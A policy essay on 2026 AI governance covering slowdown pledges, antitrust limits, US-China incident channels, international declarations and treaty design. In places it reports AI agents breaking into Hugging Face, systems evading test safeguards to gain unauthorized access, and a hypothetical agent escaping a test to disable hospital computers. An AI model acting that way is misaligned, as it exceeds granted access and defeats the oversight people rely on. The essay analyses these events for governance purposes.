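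Planned share offerings seem to have been a weaker obstacle than many people expected. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" because of safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its offering on 19 November, raised $81.3 billion and announced its training delay 11 days later. It is too early to know whether shareholders would accept a much longer delay.

Competition law is a problem for conditional promises. A company may decide by itself to train its models more slowly, but if rivals agree to do so, a court may see an illegal agreement to restrict what customers can buy. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition lawyers raised this concern within days. On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, accusing them of agreeing to hold back improvements. Amodei wanted the US government to grant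 an exemption, but *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe. The law therefore discourages the kind of promise that would reassure a company afraid of slowing down alone. It doesn't prevent a company from admitting evaluators, which may be one reason that part of the plan moved faster.

### The president and China

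President Trump had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax" and rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. His signing of the accord was a change, because officials had distrusted the outside evaluators it relies on. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord was also meant to avoid new government rules, although its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. States can act without the president, and in November California sued OpenAI. California's attorney general described OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

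The fear of China rests on the assumption that Chinese companies would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges this. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Suppose this learning saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

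That argument is strongest for delays in release, which don't slow the development of more capable models inside the companies. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead, though according to ChinaTalk they would probably keep some of it. These estimates are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without China's agreement, and the case for waiting until everyone joins would be weaker than Trump assumed.

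### Who gains from a joint slowdown?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to shut out smaller competitors. A $20 million safety audit would take 0.04% of a company's yearly revenue if it earns $50 billion, but 40% if it earns $50 million. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would write the rules for everyone. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse".

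The companies could benefit from coordination. Amodei wrote that it would provide more time without sacrificing commercial advantage, and if everyone slowed down equally, today's leaders would stay ahead. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted delays that their rivals didn't share. They also released cheaper models four days after the subscribers sued, so they were still competing on price.

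Ya Libnan gives Sacks the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. This is a reason to regulate some small companies, but it doesn't help them pay for an audit. California's law deals with the cost by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A slowdown limited to the most capable models would likewise mainly affect the companies asking for it.

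A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule harmful. DuPont stood to gain from international controls on CFCs, but they still protected the ozone layer. Governments set those limits and could tighten them, whereas under the White House accord the companies meet to set their own standards. A law would answer much of Gomez's objection if legislators wrote it independently. It would also ease the problem with competition law, since a company that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals. Amodei has asked for such a law, but Altman and Brockman's proposal gives the government no role.

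## Declarations and talks on AI between governments since 2023

Governments had been issuing joint statements about AI for almost three years when Amodei asked them for a law. The table lists the main statements and their signatories at launch. Some governments may be missing because they weren't invited rather than because they refused to sign.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Notable absentees | What it binds them to do |
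|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Nothing specific |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US | China | Nothing specific |
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, UK | Nothing specific |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organisation | 16 July 2026 | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | US | Set up an organisation in Shanghai |
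| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, UK, France | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | US, China, Germany; Google, Meta, xAI | Disclose risks and be able to shut models down, with no penalties |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | US and 9 partners | China, all EU countries | Work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology |

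The Bletchley Declaration is the only one of these seven texts that both the United States and China signed. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England agreed that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to keep studying the risks together. The Seoul text, published by the UK government, contains a similar call for more cooperation on safety.

Governments can also refuse to sign a text because it is vague. The UK did not sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, partly because it thought the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little about national security. The United States also declined to sign, but for nearly opposite reasons. Its vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation.

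China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and no country formally announced its membership until the signing ceremony a year later, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Most of the founding members are African or Asian. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and governance, which need not involve limiting what members build.

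### From a call to a declaration

Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched the Call for Control as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, had 22 initial signatories and invited other leaders to sign. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability.

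Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Creating the institution first could save time later, as the agency's early start did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call neither creates an agency nor defines the levels of capability, so governments would still have to negotiate both.

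Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration. Four of these governments (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK) had not been among the Call's first supporters. Fifteen of the Call's original 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, are not on the list of signatories in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

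Jurkovich's definition of a norm requires a duty, a defined actor and a specific action. In the Paris promises, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build ways of shutting a model down, even during training. These promises meet the definition. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so someone must decide when it is appropriate. On sharing reports of incidents, the signatories set no deadlines and only recognise the value of better arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

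The companies' signatures matter because OpenAI and Anthropic signed and the US government did not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies train 70 of every 100 frontier models, Chinese companies 20 and everyone else 10. A promise kept only by developers outside the United States and China would cover 10 models. If OpenAI and Anthropic train half of the American models and also keep the promise, it would cover 45. In this way, a group of middle-sized countries can gain influence over a technology that it mostly doesn't make.

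Enforcement is harder to extend in this way. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For an American company at home, that authority is the US government, which did not sign and has no general law on frontier AI. France can apply EU law to models that OpenAI offers in Europe, but it has much less power over a model the company uses only in its American offices.

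### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other outside these groups. Their officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi took up AI again in May 2026, when they agreed in Beijing to hold a formal dialogue, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In July, officials were planning the dialogue's first talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

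Trump's public statements did not suggest that he was preparing to negotiate. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*). Just before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed (Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

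His officials were meanwhile pursuing a narrower agreement. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a way for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) quotes his aim of "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Five days later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists both among the results of the summit.

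Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, this was because he believed that the United States led by at least a year, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Dulles had reasoned similarly about the Soviet Union in 1955. An alert channel is easier to accept because neither side has to give up its competitive position.

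Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies. In public they sounded far apart, and Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails, the two of us", explaining that superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

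These statements can be reconciled because Trump was rejecting rules written by many governments, while a deal between two presidents lets him veto any term. In September 2025, his government had likewise rejected calls for a legally binding global oversight body, preferring voluntary frameworks, according to Fast Company (2025).

Bessent described another result of the Shenzhen meeting in two different ways in one CNBC interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no *major* military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. No written statement from the talks contains either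 version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*.

### What was working by December

In mid-November the incident channel was not yet operating, and the two governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026). As of early December, neither government had announced whether the channel was running (Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*).

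Progress on the AI channel is not yet slow compared with the Cold War hotline. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union took eight months to agree on a hotline and another 71 days to switch it on. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the Washington summit. But the hotline agreement specified the cables, equipment and route, and the two governments at the summit have published nothing comparable about the AI channel.

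The dialogue has produced less. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government published a shared testing method afterwards. The guardrails had no written text, and the evidence for the understanding on military decisions was Bessent's account.

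*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular meetings could be worthwhile even if they produce no documents, since an official is more likely to believe a late-night warning from someone they know. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this habit is forming.

### Do rival clubs help or hinder?

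By late 2026 there were roughly three groups of governments. China had its organisation in Shanghai. The United States had Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Its members signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting. The third group, mostly middle-sized countries, had produced the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration.

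The groups overlap. Five of America's nine partners in San Francisco had also supported the Call or signed in Paris: Australia, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. The groups also don't all compete over the same norm. The San Francisco Declaration concerns theft, smuggling, ports and power supplies, so a country could sign it and still join a treaty on safety testing.

A small group can produce a text quickly. The Paris signatories agreed on something more detailed within seven weeks of the Call, whereas China took a year to turn a proposal into a signed agreement. But the Paris promises add little to what companies such as Anthropic were already doing, and by the argument of Downs and colleagues, shallow promises are quick to make. At the military AI summit in A Coruña, too, a more detailed text got fewer signatures.

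Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the dialogue, before China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a ceremony in Shanghai in July. Rivalry between the clubs therefore didn't start the talks, though it may have made the Americans keener. Some Chinese commentators, however, say that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground after China formed the partnerships (Asia Times, 2026).

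The reason to think that clubs slow agreement is that no club includes both critical states. China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings". The day after the declaration, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders still met that Thursday and promised more than they had in September. Any damage the clubs did was to the content of the talks, not their timing. Trump's belief that he was winning seems to have been the larger obstacle.

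Rival standards could cause more delay later. In the earlier model of 100 states with trade penalties, an outsider joins once more than 50 others have. Suppose 60 states have adopted safety rules, but in two clubs of 30 that each penalise everyone outside them. If the same precautions satisfy both clubs, an outsider that adopts them escapes both penalties. Its payoff is 57.5 if it joins and 57 if it stays out, so it joins. If the clubs demand different precautions and the outsider can adopt only one set, it still faces the other club's penalty of 1.5. Joining then yields only 56, so it stays out. Both clubs may therefore stall at 30 members unless they recognise each other's tests, which would make them work like one large club.

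No AI club yet penalises outsiders for ignoring safety, so this is a warning about the future. But it makes the signatories' agreement in the Paris Declaration to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to build a public collection of testing methods, more important than it looks. If Chinese testers could use the same methods, it would be much easier to merge standards later.

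Withholding chips is the obvious penalty, since Pax Silica's members make much of the equipment that AI needs. But as with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the threat is weaker against a country that can supply itself. Trump made the same point about chips when he said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was building up its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind, so the threat may still have some effect for a while.

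### Did the incidents of 2026 speed governments up?

Several of these agreements followed soon after AI systems had misbehaved in public, which suggests that governments acted out of fear after arguments had failed to persuade them. The order of events in 2026 gives some support to this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Trump and Xi agree to hold talks on AI |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
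| 12 September | Amodei publishes his plan for slowing down |
| 20 September | The US proposes incident alerts to China |
| 21 September | Leaders launch the Call for Control |
| 25 September | The US and China agree to set up an incident channel |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Declaration |
| Mid-November | A series of technology outages hits the United States |
| 20 November | Trump announces joint guardrails |

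The Call is the clearest case. Its signatories refer to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", which fits the Hugging Face break-in about two months earlier. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* also cites reports of such behaviour as the trigger. But Støre said he was responding to warnings from AI companies, and the Call came only nine days after Amodei's essay. The two explanations overlap, because Amodei was himself reacting partly to the break-in. The incident seems to have first alarmed a company, which then alarmed governments.

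Much of the bunching in September is due to the calendar. The General Assembly meets every autumn, and officials had been planning Xi's visit since at least July. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Agents from one of these companies had broken into another. Without the incident, leaders would probably still have discussed AI that week, but they might not have chosen to agree on incident reporting.

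The same caution applies to November. KJZZ links Trump's change of tone to pressure over the outages, which had already led to the White House's cyber director losing the job. The government said it had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused them. Politicians can become more nervous about AI because of an event that didn't involve it, and a government that reacts to such an event may write the wrong rule.

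The incidents did not change the American position on binding rules. In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI may cross (Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)). With less than four weeks left, none of the texts in the first table came close to such an agreement. The Chinese position on the danger may have moved further. On 16 November an article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

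The discovery of the ozone hole also came after talks had begun, and governments signed binding limits about two years later. By that standard, it is too early to expect a treaty four or five months after the Hugging Face incident. But the ozone hole returned every spring, which kept reminding negotiators of the problem, whereas a company can fix the flaw behind an AI incident within weeks, and attention may then fade.

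### What would make these texts a solution

The incident channel is the easiest of these agreements to test as a governance solution. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and shut down hospital computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack. The channel would have worked if American officials warned them in time, and the Chinese officials believed the warning and responded less drastically than they would have without it.

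For that to happen, both governments need a shared definition of a serious incident, staff who answer at any hour, and occasional drills. They also need companies to report incidents to their own governments promptly. The Paris signatories were vague about company reporting, so a channel between capitals could go unused in a real emergency because officials hadn't been told about it.

A similar test for the Paris Declaration would be whether a developer delays or changes a model because of an evaluation. A complete public record of evaluation results would be progress but would prove only that people had run the evaluations. The understanding on military decisions is the hardest to judge, for the same reason that a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify.

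The head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, asked for several of these measures on 5 December. Wickham reports in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* that she proposed crisis hotlines, incident reporting and testing as subjects on which the West and China could agree without agreeing on everything else. Pylas (2026) reports in *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* that the UK also plans to use its G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could weaken the agreement.

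The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, backs the proposed global institution and has warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, told cash.ch that seeking a worldwide deal would take years while the companies carried on. He argues that the EU and the United States could use existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. Prosecutors would still need laws that cover unintended harm, and they could do little about a developer that stayed out of both jurisdictions.

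## Proposals for reaching agreement faster, and the case against haste

Spielkamp fears that a worldwide deal on AI would take years. Governments and companies could try to shorten the process. Several proposals aim to do this, each by addressing a different cause of delay.

| Proposal | Delay it could shorten | Delay it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitments | Waiting for someone else to go first | Winning over those who would rather free-ride |
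| Text drafted in advance, with a trigger | Drafting during an emergency | Agreeing that the trigger has been reached |
| Provisional application | Waiting for ratification | Negotiating the text |
| Framework treaty | Settling every detail before signing | Settling the details afterwards |
| AI facilitation | Finding out what everyone could accept | Approval at home, and deliberate holding out |
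| AI monitoring | Negotiating inspections that protect secrets | Deciding how to punish cheating |

### Promises that take effect together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. A conditional commitment addresses this problem because it binds no laboratory until enough others have made the same commitment.

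Suppose five companies are each willing to delay their next model by six months, but only as part of a large enough group.

| Company | Smallest group it would join, counting itself |
|---|---|
| A | 2 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 3 |
| D | 4 |
| E | 5 |

If they act one at a time, nobody starts, because even A is waiting for another company. Suppose they instead give their conditions to a referee, who announces the largest group in which every member's condition is met. All five then start on the same day. If E refuses to take part, the other four still go ahead. If D then insists on a group of five, only A, B and C go ahead. If C also insists on five, nobody starts, because B needs a third member and A won't start alone.

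The referee removes the risk of going first, but E can still free-ride. E knows that the other four will slow down without it, so it may stay out and try to overtake them. A company could also promise to slow down only if so many others join that it would never have to act, and still get credit for the promise.

American states have used this design for presidential elections. Since 2007, states have been joining a compact to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but it takes effect only when its members hold 270 of the 538 votes. By 2024 they held 209. States gave up nothing by joining early, but those that disliked the idea still did not join.

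The condition also has to be clear. In 2007 the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 30% by 2020 instead of 20% if other developed countries made "comparable" cuts. It never moved to the higher target, and nobody outside the EU had the authority to decide whether others had done enough.

Anthropic makes a similar offer in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It adds that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but its offer specifies none of these. Verifying a pause would also be difficult, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

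*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have employees pledge to stop work on advancing AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory in the world signed too. During that time, they could take leave or work only on safety. Employees would first answer a survey about what terms they would accept, and the results could be useful even if nobody ever paused. But requiring enough signatures at every laboratory lets the staff of any one of them block the pledge, much as any of the 44 states whose ratification the nuclear test ban needs can keep it from taking effect.

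### Conditional promises and competition law

A public conditional promise can also be evidence in court. Felstead explains that when rivals agree to limit output, American judges usually condemn the deal without considering its justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Felstead compares three kinds of pause. If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and orders pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test can still stop another's work. A formal pact is the riskiest because the commitments and penalties that would make companies keep to it also help prove that it exists.

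Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint four subscribers filed in September 2026 contains no leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. A company that publishes its conditions to reassure rivals may therefore be giving a future plaintiff evidence.

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing laws that protect joint research would only partly protect the companies. The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Felstead prefers a law that orders developers to stop at a stated level of danger. But Congress would have to pass it, and a private pledge was meant to avoid that kind of delay.

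### Agreements that wait for a trigger

A promise can also depend on how dangerous a technology is, rather than on what others do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could help someone make and use a catastrophic weapon. A developer would promise in advance to release such a model only if determined users could not get that help from it, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer could do neither, it would not keep the model at all. People may accept such a rule more easily before they know whose product it will stop.

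After a disaster, governments have used text prepared in advance. In 1984 and 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, negotiators turned much of this material into two treaties by September. The treaty on early notification entered into force in October, six months after the accident. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and it required governments to share information, not to give up reactors.

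*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains much stronger terms. MIRI wants to ban the development of AI that could destroy humanity. Its draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and give members 120 days to move large groups of AI chips into monitored facilities, though MIRI describes these numbers as guesses. MIRI thinks the danger is already clear enough to act without waiting for a trigger. Governments that disagree could still keep such a text ready, so they would have less to write if they changed their minds.

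A trigger can also start a negotiation. *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests calling a world constitutional convention when AI reaches a stated level of ability. In the first round, a thousand people, drawn from countries in proportion to population, might meet for a year. But the same paper discusses the risk that technology could advance thirty times faster than it does now. At that speed, a year of talks would see thirty years' worth of progress at today's rate, so the trigger would have to come well before the acceleration or also pause AI development.

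A trigger can also release countries from a promise. Forethought suggests a norm that no country may begin a runaway acceleration in AI unless most others agree or another country has already begun. This would protect countries that keep the norm, but a false report of a breach could start a race. The naval treaty of 1936 had a similar exception. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937, and it did rise because Japan refused.

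In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups cooperated much better when they knew where the danger began. An agreed trigger gives AI developers a known threshold, but crossing it carries no automatic penalty. A company close to the threshold would also have a reason to test its models badly. If a single accident could cause irreversible harm, an agreement that takes effect only after an accident would start too late.

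### Starting before ratification

Provisional application lets governments follow a treaty before it enters into force. In the fishing example, willing countries could have stopped using the sound device in 2033, when they signed, instead of in 2041.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade is the best-known case of provisional application. Governments agreed on the text in October 1947, and eight countries began to apply it provisionally on 1 January 1948. The agreement never formally entered into force, yet it governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. Governments could start quickly in part because they could keep existing laws that conflicted with many of the rules.

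In a more recent example, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 and agreed to apply it during the usual 30-day wait. Inspectors arrived on 1 October, two weeks before the treaty formally bound Syria.

Governments may be wary of this method, though. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because they judged the treaty had bound it. A legislature may also object if ministers apply rules it has not approved. And a government can usually end provisional application by giving notice, so its rivals may not be able to rely on the arrangement for long.

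A framework treaty only postpones the delay, since members sign the general aims first and add details later. Members then took another two years to agree on binding cuts for ozone and five for climate. MIRI points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty would first have to create such an agency.

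### AI tools for coordination

AI might also speed up the talks themselves. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a mediation system for groups of 3 to 300 people, which is large enough for a delegate from every UN member. The system would interview each person privately, map where the group agreed and disagreed, and propose a decision. It would then revise the proposal in response to complaints until it had as much support as possible. The system could interview everyone at once, so a larger group need not take much longer.

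Forethought thinks this is fairly feasible with current technology. But delegates would still need instructions from home, and the system could not make a parliament vote sooner. It also would not help much when everyone already knows the positions, as delegates knew of Russia's objections in the talks on autonomous weapons.

A more ambitious version would give each side an AI negotiator and give a neutral system both sides' secrets. Forethought acknowledges that the parties could still sometimes gain by misleading this system. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 how such incentives can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose a deal is worth between 0 and 100 to one side and costs the other between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely and each side knowing only its own. Without an outside subsidy, even the best possible mediator can complete the deal only when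 the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25. That mediator would capture about 84% of the possible gain, so AI could improve on human mediators but could not make every worthwhile deal happen.

Confidential monitoring would help rivals check one another. If company A wanted to prove to company B that it was keeping a promise, the two would hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would examine A's records and ask for anything missing. It would then report its answers to both companies, along with any limits on its access or attempts to mislead it, and the system would delete A's data. This could provide the inspection needed in Armstrong's race model, one that reveals a team's precautions but not its progress.

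This tool is much further from ready. A dishonest company could show the auditor fake records, and both sides would need to know that the auditor was running the agreed software. If many agreements relied on the same AI model, one flaw could undermine them all. Even a perfect auditor could only detect cheating, and someone would still have to punish it.

Forethought warns that the same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plan coups. It still expects developing some versions to do more good than harm, partly because others will probably build them anyway. It also expects businesses to adopt the tools before diplomats do. If so, the tools could make it easier for companies to collude before they help governments agree.

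### The case against early uniform rules

All these proposals assume that earlier agreement is better. Critics reply that lawmakers know least about a technology when it is new, that widely adopted rules are hard to change, and that a uniform rule stops people from trying alternatives. If all three claims are true, fast and wide adoption could make a mistake permanent.

The point about ignorance is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, and it is hard to dispute. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give the example of solar power, which kept growing by about 25% a year while forecasters predicted for more than a decade that its growth would level off or decline. Winter and Bullock expect AI to be unusually difficult to regulate well. But the solar forecasters expected too little change. Regulators who made the same mistake about AI could write rules that were too weak or came too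 late, so ignorance is a reason to expect errors in both directions.

Thierer calls the usual approach to regulation "build-and-freeze" because governments write rules and rarely revisit them. Besides the 68% of US federal regulations that had never been updated, 17% had been updated only once. Some of these rules may not have needed updating, so the figures don't show how many were obsolete. How easily people can correct a rule also depends on who must agree to the change, as the contrast between the ozone treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention showed.

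Trying different rules reduces the risk that every country adopts one that fails. Suppose there are five possible safety rules, each with an independent 50% chance of working. If all countries adopt the same rule, there is a 50% chance that it fails everywhere. If five groups of countries each try a different rule, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, and the other groups can then copy it. This assumes that governments can recognise success and are willing to learn from it.

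### Thierer's alternative

Thierer proposes relying more on soft law. His main example is self-driving cars, for which Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a national law. The US Department of Transportation instead published voluntary safety guidance in 2017 and 2018, numbering the versions like software releases. Thierer admits that informal rules may not make people safer and that regulators may change course suddenly.

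*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) proposes a temporary halt to certain new AI rules. Existing laws, such as those on fraud and civil rights, would still apply. The halt would give small companies room to experiment and officials time to see which problems need a new law. Thierer worries that state legislatures are moving too fast, because legislators had introduced more than 900 AI bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

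His precedents also show a weakness in the idea. Congress temporarily restricted taxes on internet access in 1998 and made the restriction permanent in 2016. A 2004 law that limits safety regulation of commercial human spaceflight runs until 2028. A temporary ban on rules can be as hard to reverse as a rule, because the companies that benefit will defend it.

Thierer's proposal also conflicts with the case for experiments. Fifty states with different laws would try more alternatives than a single national policy would, and his own 2022 paper praised local experimentation. He replies that a company selling AI nationwide has to obey every state's laws, so one large state can in effect set policy for the rest. That is a good argument against conflicting rules for the same model, but a weaker one against different rules for how local police or schools use AI.

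The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, agrees that soft law is generally fast, flexible and widely adopted, but asks what would turn such "sandcastle policies" into lasting rules. The AI companies' safety policies prepared the way for binding law in California, which suggests that soft law works better as a step toward binding law than as a substitute for it.

### Expiry dates and reviews

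Supporters of early rules can give them expiry dates to address the worry that they will become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But an expiry date can also end a useful rule, as it did when New START lapsed without a successor, and it lets governments that dislike a rule end it simply by blocking its renewal.

A scheduled review has the opposite bias, because the rule continues unless members agree to change it. MIRI's draft treaty combines unlimited duration with a review every three years. The head of its proposed agency could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. The main articles would be much harder to change, because a single member could block an amendment. This makes sense if the drafters are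 more certain of the treaty's aim than of its numerical limits, but a mistaken aim could remain in place for a long time.

Expiry dates also limit the cost of acting too early. Suppose a safety rule costs $20 billion a year and expires after three years, for a total of $60 billion. If it might prevent a disaster costing $10 trillion, it is worth adopting if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points. If the disaster would cost only $100 billion, the rule would have to lower the chance by more than 60 percentage points, and waiting to learn more would usually be wiser.

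Thierer accepts part of this argument. He writes that precaution is most justified when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or threaten life and limb. The dispute is largely about whether the harms from advanced AI belong in that category.

Rules can do irreversible harm too. If regulators delay a useful drug, ending the rule later does not help patients who have already died. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a working pause on AI would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide, and that governments could not enforce the pause against large countries that refused. If governments built such a system, they might keep it after the danger had passed.

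### When each side is right

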